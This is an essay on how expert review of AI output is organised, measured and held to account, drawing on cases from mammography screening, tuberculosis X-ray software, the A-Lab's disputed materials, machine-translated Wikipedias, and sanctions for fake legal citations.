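Medicine has gone further than nuclear licensing in letting AI affect decisions. The simplest use is to change the order in which radiologists read scans, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 devices that flag urgent-looking images. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a paper by FDA researchers, models how these devices affect waiting times. In its simulations of brain imaging, patients with the conditions the devices target waited less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer.

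Suppose one radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes ten minutes to read an average scan, though reading times vary widely. Under the standard queueing formula, a scan waits 40 minutes on average. If a device moves one scan in five to the front of the queue, those scans wait about 10 minutes and the rest about 48. The average is still 40 minutes because the device adds no reading time. A stroke patient whom the device misses waits longer than before, and so does a patient with an emergency that no device looks for.

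This may well be a good trade, since a few minutes matter far more for some conditions than for others. Mastrianni and colleagues found that ranking the flagged conditions by urgency generally helped the most urgent patients more than putting all flagged scans in one fast queue, though it delayed other patients more. But such devices don't relieve a shortage of radiologists, and a hospital that measured only the waits of flagged patients would overestimate the benefit.

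### Replacing the second reader of mammograms

Swedish breast screening shows how AI can save review time. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram separately, which takes many specialist hours to find about five cancers per 1,000 women. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to an AI-supported one. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and any areas the software had marked.

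Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
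| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 1.5% of women | 1.4% of women |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Assuming a plausible pace of 50 readings an hour, this saved about 970 hours.

The interval cancers are the most important safety result because they include tumours that the readers missed. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in their rate with AI-supported reading, and it did. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which shows that the method is about as safe as double reading but not that it is safer. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.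 Some of the additional tumours would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish the two.

A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in the trial, so it is not evidence that the software can clear women alone. It also tested only one product in one part of Sweden, with readers who were used to screening. It is still the best evidence in this area that AI can reduce expert work without letting more errors through, partly because screening programmes can measure their mistakes. Sweden has many patients and good cancer registers, and the outcome usually becomes clear within two years. Even so, the interval-cancer results came nearly five years after the first enrolment, and five geneticists with 40 reports a week could not run a trial so large and long.

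MASAI doesn't match either prediction. A shortage of radiologists was a reason to adopt AI, and the programme kept enough review to find out whether it was safe. This was easier because Sweden started with two readers for each scan and could remove one. Reducing review is a much bigger step where a service has only one reader or none.

### Chest X-rays where nobody can read them

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, mostly in countries with few radiologists. A mobile X-ray machine can screen hundreds of people a day, but the images are no use if nobody can interpret them. Software can score each image for signs of the disease within about a minute. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has advised that programmes may use such software in place of a human reader when screening people aged 15 or over. The recommendation is conditional, and the organisation rated the certainty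 of the evidence as low.

People with a high score from the software give a sputum sample, and a laboratory makes the diagnosis by testing it for the bacterium's DNA. An X-ray can't reliably distinguish active tuberculosis from old scars or other lung diseases, so without the laboratory test a programme would treat many people unnecessarily.

Suppose a team screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have tuberculosis, and the software finds 90% of cases and correctly clears 70% of everyone else. Those two rates are the World Health Organization's minimum targets for a test of this kind. Suppose also that the laboratory test detects 90% of the cases it is used on and gives a false positive for 1% of people without the disease.

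| | Software alone | Software, then laboratory test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who need a laboratory test | 0 | 3,060 |
| People with tuberculosis whom the team treats | 90 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| People without it whom the team treats | 2,970 | about 30 |

The software cuts the number of laboratory tests by more than two thirds, and the tests then remove 99% of its false alarms. But the tests can't correct the cases it misses, because the ten people with tuberculosis whom it cleared never give a sample. The team may tell them they are well. The team could look for missed cases by testing randomly chosen people with low scores, but only about one in 700 of them would have the disease, so measuring the miss rate accurately would take thousands of tests.

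In some settings, software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is better and cheaper than local experts. Qin and colleagues (2021) compared five products with radiologists on X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, all of whom also had a laboratory test for the disease. All five products did better than the radiologists, and using them to choose whom to test would have halved the number of laboratory tests while finding more than 90% of cases. The products did worse on older people and on those who had had tuberculosis before, so a programme should use data from local patients to set its threshold for testing.

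A randomised trial of 1,462 adults with a cough in Malawi (MacPherson and colleagues, 2021) came closer to comparing the software with usual care in a place with few people to read X-rays. Among those who started tuberculosis treatment, the median wait was 11 days with usual care and one day in the group that had computer-read X-rays. That group also had extra HIV testing, and few people in the trial started treatment at all, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

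### Worse than an expert, better than nothing

An AI system that reads X-rays with little human review can be worse than a specialist and still better than leaving the X-rays unread. People who disagree about such systems are often comparing them with different alternatives. A radiologists' association may compare the software with a radiologist, while a doctor in a rural clinic may compare it with having nobody look at the X-ray. Utah's regulators made a similar point about patients who go without their prescriptions.

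For screening, AI is better than no reading when

cases found that would otherwise go untreated × benefit of treating one > healthy people treated × harm of treating one.

With the laboratory test, the team in the tuberculosis example treats 81 ill people and about 30 healthy ones. Screening is worthwhile unless the harm of treating a healthy person is more than 2.7 times the benefit of treating an ill one, which is very unlikely. Without the test, the team treats 33 healthy people for each ill one. Tuberculosis treatment takes months and can damage the liver, so in that case doing nothing could be better. Limited expert review is acceptable here mainly because an independent test follows, not because of the software's quality.

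The left side of the inequality shrinks if many patients would have gone to a clinic anyway, and shrinks further if an all-clear persuades sick people to stay at home. Supporters of using AI with little review therefore need trials that compare it with the care patients get now and follow up the people the AI cleared. Comparisons with radiologists on stored images can't provide this evidence, however well the software performs.

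Opponents need to show either that the software's errors do more harm than having no reader, or that expert care would have arrived without the AI. The second is a serious possibility, because a health ministry with software that works tolerably well may feel less pressure to train radiologists, leaving patients permanently with care that is only better than nothing. A reasonable test would be to compare how many radiologists similar regions hired after some of them adopted the software. Until someone does this, withholding the software seems the worse choice for tuberculosis, since these patients have no reader today and the radiologists may never come.

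The comparison with having no expert helps the nuclear industry much less. A patient with untreated tuberculosis gets sicker while waiting, but a reactor waiting for a licence can't release radiation. Delay does harm if the reactor would have replaced a coal plant, whose pollution kills people, and the industry could try to measure that harm. It would also have to show that licensing is what delays reactors. In the last expansion, according to Freedom Bunker, the NRC grew to about 4,000 staff by 2010 to handle a wave of applications, but most of them came to nothing anyway.

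Critics of AI-written licence documents also need evidence, because human drafts contain errors too. Idaho National Laboratory's planned mock review could provide some if the organisers put the same known faults into an AI-written and a human-written safety analysis, gave each analysis to a separate group of reviewers, and recorded the faults each group found and the hours it spent.

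## How errors are found after an output has been accepted

In the invented network, about 1.1 serious errors a week, or about 58 a year, get past the five geneticists. Once a report is in a patient's file, nobody has the job of checking it for mistakes, so an error is found only if a later event exposes it.

### How a missed error comes to light

Some errors are found when somebody uses the result and it doesn't work. Suppose a report identifies a genetic variant as the cause of a boy's severe seizures, and a hospital later tests his family. If his healthy grandfather has the same variant, it probably isn't the cause. This check takes the geneticists almost no effort, but it happens only if someone tests the grandfather.

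A fault in a research result is more likely to be found when more people use the result. If each user has a 2% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that at least one will notice it is 87% with 100 users, but only about 10% with five.

Errors are also found when somebody repeats the work and gets a different answer. In 2010 the journal *Science* published a claim that bacteria from a Californian lake could live on arsenic instead of phosphorus. Two teams reported in 2012 that they could not confirm it, but *Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025, according to Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026). That claim was famous, and few laboratories would spend months repeating an obscure one. In a small field, the people able to do it may also be friends or rivals of the original researchers.

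Harm can also expose an error, but only if someone connects the harm to the output. A child on the wrong drug may keep having seizures, but this also happens to many children who are treated correctly. A doctor with hundreds of similar patients might notice a pattern, but a doctor at a clinic with two patients who have the same rare disorder almost certainly won't.

Finally, an outsider may audit the work, but they need the right expertise, access to the data and a reason to spend the time. If the only qualified people in a region are the five who approved the reports, the network will have to find an auditor from outside the region.

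### Why a low error count can mislead

These routes determine how many errors anyone hears about:

reported errors = true errors × chance of detection.

Suppose two fields each rely on 20 faulty results. If each result has 100 users in the first field and five in the second, users will report about 17 errors in the first and about two in the second. Comparing these counts would make the smaller field seem much more reliable, although both rely on the same number of faulty results.

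The genetics network could make the same mistake. If each of its 58 missed errors has a 10% chance of surfacing, it will hear about roughly six, or 0.3% of its 2,080 released reports, when the true rate is 2.8%. The count would also rise if the network started looking harder for errors, and a manager might then think the AI was getting worse.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows how a few specialists can overturn a claim after publication. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure the products by X-ray diffraction, which gives evidence of how the atoms are arranged. Software interprets the results and chooses the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

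Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon posted objections online. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him and suggested a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). Their team reconstructed the diffraction data from the published graphs and fitted it again. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none of the materials was new.

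The main objection was that the predictions did not account for disorder. They placed each element in its own set of positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. For example, the predicted structure of one magnesium nickel oxide kept the two metals apart, which should have produced a peak at about 21 degrees in the diffraction pattern. The measured pattern had no such peak.

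The size of the crystal's repeating unit also pointed to an ordinary mixture, of a kind chemists had studied for years. The unit measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a random mixture that is one quarter nickel should measure about 4.203, which is the A-Lab's figure.

Leeman and colleagues looked most closely at the 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help. They found at least one problem with 35 of them:

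- 24 had no evidence of the predicted ordering;
- 18 had very poor fits to the data;
- for 8, the analysis used a different structure from the predicted one;
- 3 were correctly identified but already known.

Five of the disordered compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the results. He accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in early 2026. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed this work.

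| Account | Compounds attempted | Compounds made | New to science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original paper, 2023 | 58 | 41 | 41 |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 58 | mostly known compounds, many misidentified | 0 |
| Correction, 2026 | 57 | 36, plus 4 inconclusive | no longer claimed |

The correction dropped one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. Its 36 successes are a different set from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, and they include partly disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The two sides still disagree largely because the A-Lab's team counts a disordered version as a success, while the critics count it as a different material that somebody had usually made before. The claim that attracted the attention was that a robot had discovered dozens of new materials, and the critics were right to dispute it.

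Later work supports their concern about disorder. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only three were entirely new and formed a predicted ordered structure, while ten formed disordered versions. The team used different compounds from the A-Lab's and melted metals together instead of heating powders, so this was not a repeat of the A-Lab's experiments. Novelty was also hard to check. Three of the compounds that formed were already known, but the team found the earlier papers only in a second, more thorough search.

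The A-Lab is still running, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). In one recent project there, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), researchers still identified the products mainly by X-ray diffraction. That may be enough to tell whether a reaction has started, but a claim to have made a new material needs more evidence. According to Leeman and colleagues, chemical societies also ask for a measurement of which elements the material contains. Xu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) that autonomous laboratories should count confirmed claims separately from completed experiments.

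The original run took 17 days and the correction took more than two years, even though the paper appeared in *Nature* and included its diffraction patterns. If it had appeared in a less prominent journal or without those patterns, Palgrave might never have seen the claim or been able to test it. The correction still hasn't reached every reader. A public archive's copy of the paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gives the new count in its abstract but still has a summary line about 41 novel compounds.

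### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

The A-Lab's critics could read the evidence, but in the smallest editions of Wikipedia there may be almost nobody who can tell that an article is wrong. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Jacob Judah, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the Greenlandic edition, written in a language with about 57,000 speakers. It had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took charge of it. Wehr thought that perhaps one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed.

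People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and more and more of them were pasting in machine translations. Some sentences were meaningless, and one article gave Canada's population as 41, presumably because the word "million" had disappeared. Wehr deleted almost everything. In 2025 he asked Wikipedia's language committee to close the edition, and it agreed.

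Other languages have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Judah's audit of the edition in Inuktitut, spoken in Arctic Canada, suggested that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine translation. These are rough estimates by volunteers and a journalist, and a machine-translated sentence isn't necessarily wrong. But a Hawaiian-language scholar said that about 35% of the words on some pages of the Hawaiian edition were incomprehensible.

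Errors can go unnoticed even in a language with many speakers if few of them read the articles. More than a million people say they speak Scots, but an American teenager who didn't speak it wrote or edited tens of thousands of articles on Scots Wikipedia over about seven years. The problem became widely known only in 2020, when a reader complained on Reddit. No AI was involved, but machine translation now lets people add such text much faster.

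These errors can also spread to AI systems. Developers train language models and translation software on Wikipedia, which for some small languages is one of the few large sources of text. A bad translation can become training data for the next translation system, whose output somebody may then paste back into Wikipedia. Judah found that Google Translate gave "June" as the meaning of the word for January in Fulfulde, a West African language, while ChatGPT gave August or September. Those mistakes may have come from somewhere other than Wikipedia. Deleting a bad article doesn't undo its effect on models already trained on it.

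Editors have tried several responses besides deletion. A Fulfulde speaker in Nigeria corrected articles by hand, including a largely unreadable one about cowpeas, an important crop. Wikipedia's translation tool measures how much of the machine's text a translator has left unchanged and can block publication if the share is too high. This probably stops the laziest contributions, but someone who doesn't know the language can change words without improving them. The edition in Inari Saami, which only a few hundred people speak in Finland, has done better by having fluent speakers edit its more than 6,000 articles. A small community can evidently maintain quality if it controls how much text comes in.

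### Verification debt

*Verification debt* consists of accepted claims that others build on although nobody has adequately checked them. The term adapts "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) say in *Managing Verification Debt* that an unchecked idea creates debt once somebody uses it to support another claim or a decision, but not while everyone treats it as provisional. They cite OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts as a case in which work was produced faster than it was checked.

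Small error rates add up when one result depends on many others. If ten unchecked claims each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Withdrawing a claim also takes more work as more reports come to rely on it. Suppose a geneticist could have checked a claim about a variant in two hours, but the network puts it in a shared database unchecked. Three later reports rely on it, three more rely on each of those, and another three rely on each of those, making 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 dependent reports. If the original claim proves false, checking them all at two hours each takes 78 hours, which is more than a week and a half of the five geneticists' combined review time. Many of the reports may be right for other reasons, but somebody has to check each one to find out.

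Later use can also test a claim. If 39 laboratories build something that would fail if the claim were false, and everything works, the claim is probably true. But 39 reports that simply repeat the database entry are no better evidence than one. Celik and Al-Hashimi give a similar warning about claims that support one another in a circle.

In mathematics, a correct result can leave work undone too. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues this in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, an essay that Terence Tao published on his blog in September. Cohn writes that the main value of a solution is the understanding it gives people, and that a discovery contributes little until others have absorbed it. He says AI often produces messy, poorly motivated proofs, and going through one carefully can be exceptionally unpleasant and slow. Mathematicians also get less credit for clarifying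 a result than for finding it, so the clarifying work may not get done.

Cohn cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about how whole numbers add and factorise. Cohn argues that even if the proof is valid, it has had less impact than it should because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully. Prominent specialists believe the proof has a serious gap, so the difficulty may lie in the mathematics and not only in the writing. The example still shows how an unreadable argument can leave researchers unsure what they can build on.

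Tao has said that mathematics now produces proofs faster than people can verify or digest them. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, expects OpenAI's results to hold up because people can check the Lean versions, but says it is still unclear whether the manuscripts contain proofs that people can learn from. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao has suggested building libraries of rough, automatically generated proofs for people to refine. Such libraries would at least make it obvious which proofs nobody has worked through yet.

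### Recording what was checked

Several researchers want a permanent record of who checked what. Zong and Zhang propose attaching each check to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper, and grading the check on eight levels. The lowest is a note that the paper is relevant to some topic. Higher levels include checking one step of a proof, auditing a method, rerunning the code and replicating the finding with new data. On this scale, Leeman and colleagues' work on the A-Lab would count as an audit, since they reanalysed the existing data but did not make the compounds themselves. Claims that no expert had examined would carry a label saying so.

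Celik and Al-Hashimi also propose recording which claims depend on which. A research team would map its questions, assumptions, sources and tests, and name a reviewer for each important item. Before an important decision, an accountable person would have to resolve the outstanding checks or explicitly accept the risk. If a claim later failed, the team could use the map to find everything that relied on that claim.

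Neither proposal has been tested. Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that a neat diagram could make a weak argument look stronger, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. Keeping the record also takes time. If it took the geneticists five minutes per report, they would check about one fewer report each week.

Corrections don't reliably reach the work that depends on the corrected source. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited work after its retraction, and only 5.4% of the passages mentioned the retraction.

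Genetics also has a working shared record in ClinVar, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. It lists laboratories' judgements about variants and uses stars to show how much review each has had. In 2017 Steven Harrison and colleagues reported that four laboratories had compared their entries for 6,169 variants and agreed on about 88% of them. The laboratories then reassessed 242 of the disagreements and resolved 87%. This is good evidence that a shared record helps specialists find errors, although comparing entries can't reveal a mistake that every laboratory has made.

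### Random audits and incident reports

A planned random audit is the only one of these remedies that estimates how many errors nobody has reported. Suppose the network draws 200 of last year's 2,080 reports at random and sends them to geneticists elsewhere, who find 70% of serious errors. They would expect to find about four. Scaling up gives

4 ÷ 0.7 × 2,080 ÷ 200 ≈ 59 errors in the year.

With only four errors found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 150. Even 16 is well above the six that had surfaced, so the audit would show that most errors were going unnoticed. The audit would take 400 hours, or eight weeks of the network's review time. A smaller audit every year would be easier to staff, and the network could combine the results if the AI system had not changed much.

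Audits have worked well for language data. In 2022 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues published an audit of 205 collections of text, each in a particular language, that researchers use to train AI. Volunteers read samples from each collection and found that at least 15 contained no usable text. Many of the faults were obvious even to people who weren't fluent in the language. An audit can therefore save some expert time by starting with less qualified readers, as long as nobody assumes the text is good just because those readers found no faults.

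Incident reporting is cheaper, but it depends on someone noticing a problem and deciding to report it. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' incident systems had recorded only about 14% of the events that harmed patients in its sample. Staff had not thought most of the events needed reporting. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. A wrong genetic diagnosis is usually harder to notice than a bad drug reaction, so it could be reported even less often.

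These systems are therefore poor at measuring error rates but can still be good at revealing what kinds of error occur. If a doctor reports that the AI misread one variant, the network can search for every other report that mentions that variant, since the AI may have repeated the mistake. The search works only if the network has kept the reports in a searchable form and recorded which version of the AI wrote each one.

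## Who is accountable when an output could not be fully checked

Suppose the hospital network searches its old reports and finds one that blamed a harmless variant for a girl's seizures. She has spent two years on the wrong drug, and her parents want to know who is responsible. The company that developed the AI system, the network that deployed it and the geneticist who signed the report can each blame the others.

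### What each party knew and could control

The developer knows how the system performed in testing and may have heard of similar mistakes at other hospitals. It can lower the error rate for all its customers. But it knows nothing about this girl, and it can't see how long anyone spent on her report.

The network knows that 40 reports arrive each week and that its geneticists have 50 hours to check them. Only the network can hire a sixth geneticist, sequence fewer patients or let some reports go out unread.

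The geneticist understands the medicine best and can refuse to sign, but does not control how many reports arrive. The geneticist may also know little about how the system tends to fail, unless the developer or the network shares that information.

The parents know the girl's symptoms better than anyone, but they couldn't have judged the report, and they may not know that an AI system wrote it.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

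A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person who works with an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology at the person's expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had ignored filters that kept clogging, and the designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

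In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and they had raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. But under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots enough time to take over. Elish argues that this made the pilots the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

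An AI developer could get similar protection by telling customers in its instructions to have an expert check every output. If the expert then missed an error, the product would still have worked as described.

Elish picked a few famous accidents, so her article can't show how often this happens, and it concerns public blame more than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its software. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had spent months tracing it by the time the story became public.

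A later case is closer to her prediction. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misclassified her. The car's original emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. However, she had been looking away from the road, so she did have some control over what happened.

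The main reply to Elish is that a named person can refuse to approve an output. A geneticist who will have to answer for a report has a motive to read it properly, and if the hospital can't release the report without a signature, the geneticist can also block it. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

I find no flaw in that as an account of what a signature can do, but it depends on whether refusing is realistic.

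A geneticist who won't sign 15 unread reports a week needs a manager who will accept the delay. GitHub accepted a similar delay when it let its queue of security advisories grow instead of skipping checks. If the manager would find someone else to sign, the geneticist still has a motive to refuse, but refusing won't hold the reports back.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deploying organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

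Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer needs. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes time, or that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system without it. But Article 26 also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The articles set a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing and border control.

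A developer could make review time a legal requirement, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions for the genetics system required a two-hour review of every report, a network with 50 hours for 40 reports would be breaking them. But a developer competing for customers has little reason to include such an instruction.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws, including many medical devices.

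A narrower American rule already applies to health providers and insurers that receive federal money. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. A court struck down other parts of the regulation in October 2025, but the rest remains in force (Federal Register, 2026).

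This rule also requires competence without mentioning time, but language help has to be timely as well as accurate. If the only qualified translator for a rare language is busy for a week, a hospital must either delay the discharge instructions or hand them over unreviewed. The rule lets an unqualified adult interpret speech temporarily in an emergency, but it has no matching exception for machine translation.

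Engineers have the strictest standard of the three. In the United States, a licensed engineer takes professional responsibility for plans by sealing them. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers, considers an engineer who had AI draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board concluded that using AI for the plans was acceptable in itself, but sealing them without proper control over the work was unethical.

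The society requires engineers to be in "responsible charge" of what they seal, which means taking part from conception to completion, not just reviewing finished drawings. Read literally, this would bar engineers from sealing any design that AI had produced alone, however long they spent checking it. The board was more flexible about the report. It accepted that a thorough review had kept the work under the engineer's direction, but faulted the engineer for sharing client data and leaving out citations.

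The board's opinion is ethical guidance, but state licensing rules can be similar. According to a summary in an ethics course by NCDOT (2026), North Carolina's rule requires the person who certifies the work to have full professional knowledge of it and the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress.

| Rule | Competence | Time | More than a signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | yes, with training and authority | not stated | yes, the overseer must be able to override or stop the system |
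| US health translation rule | yes, a qualified human translator | not stated | yes, a review, but of unspecified depth |
| Engineers' responsible charge | yes, full professional knowledge | not stated, but involvement throughout the work | yes, control over the design decisions |

### Sanctions for invented court citations

Court cases provide the largest public record of people signing AI output without checking it. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, usually fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

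The true number of fakes is higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many go unnoticed and that judges don't always mention the ones they notice. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course after finding seven false or misrepresented quotations in his filing. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk had caught invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them, then filed the new version without reading it.

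It seems fair here to blame the lawyer who signed, even though time pressure contributes to many of these cases. The lawyer had a warning, knew how to look up a court decision and could have done so in minutes. US federal rules already treat a lawyer's signature as a statement that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, and they normally make the law firm jointly responsible. One state went further in 2026 and required filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That duty is easy to enforce because anyone can check the citations.

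Software could do much of this checking. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were citations to cases that don't exist and 20% were false quotations. A search of a complete database should expose both. Another 26% misrepresented real cases, and somebody has to read the decision to find those.

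It isn't clear how well sanctions deter people. The database recorded 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, but AI use was growing too. Penalties are also inconsistent. The recorded fines total about $1.15 million, or roughly $1,000 per American case. About 60% of those cases involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may not know that a chatbot can invent a court decision.

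### Deloitte's refund

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed an automated system that penalises Australian welfare recipients. Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte's study cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had commissioned the study, did not find the errors. An academic took them to a journalist. When the journalist contacted DEWR, an official asked Deloitte for an answer the same day.

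Deloitte refunded A$97,587 (22%) of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for not following appropriate review and oversight processes. DEWR published a corrected version of the report in October, and its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

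It makes sense that Deloitte paid rather than an individual consultant, because the firm set the price, chose the staff and decided how long they had for checking. But a partial refund is a weak incentive to check. If a firm could save A$30,000 by skipping a review and had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, its expected refund of about A$24,000 would still be less than it saved. The embarrassment probably hurt Deloitte far more than the refund did, although a less famous firm might not have made the news.

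### About a second per denial

A clear case of nominal review involved a system at the American health insurer Cigna that did not use modern AI. In March 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures, and passed claims that didn't match to company doctors to deny. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

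That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. A manager could have seen from these figures alone that no real review was taking place.

Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost tests, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. But patients could still get the bill. Some sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead.

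A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, taking into account the patient's history and circumstances. This requirement rules out a 1.2-second review even without a minimum review time, because nobody can consider a medical history that quickly.

### Who ends up doing the checking

When a producer skips a check, someone else often has to do it. *AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI output to a loan that the borrower leaves others to repay. The user gets a quick draft, and judges, clients or colleagues have to correct or reject it. The preprint therefore argues that organisations should measure the time AI saves across a whole workflow, not only for the person using it.

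Finding an error can take the recipient longer than the check that the producer skipped. A lawyer can confirm a real citation by opening the decision, but an opponent who can't find a case has to search several databases before telling a judge that it doesn't exist. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such orders make the person who caused the expense pay for it, but only when someone finds the error and can afford to pursue it. The academic who exposed Deloitte's errors was not under contract to check for them.

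In the genetics network, a doctor who receives a report that nobody has checked is in the same position. Even if a label warns the doctor about this, the doctor is usually less able to check the report than a geneticist.

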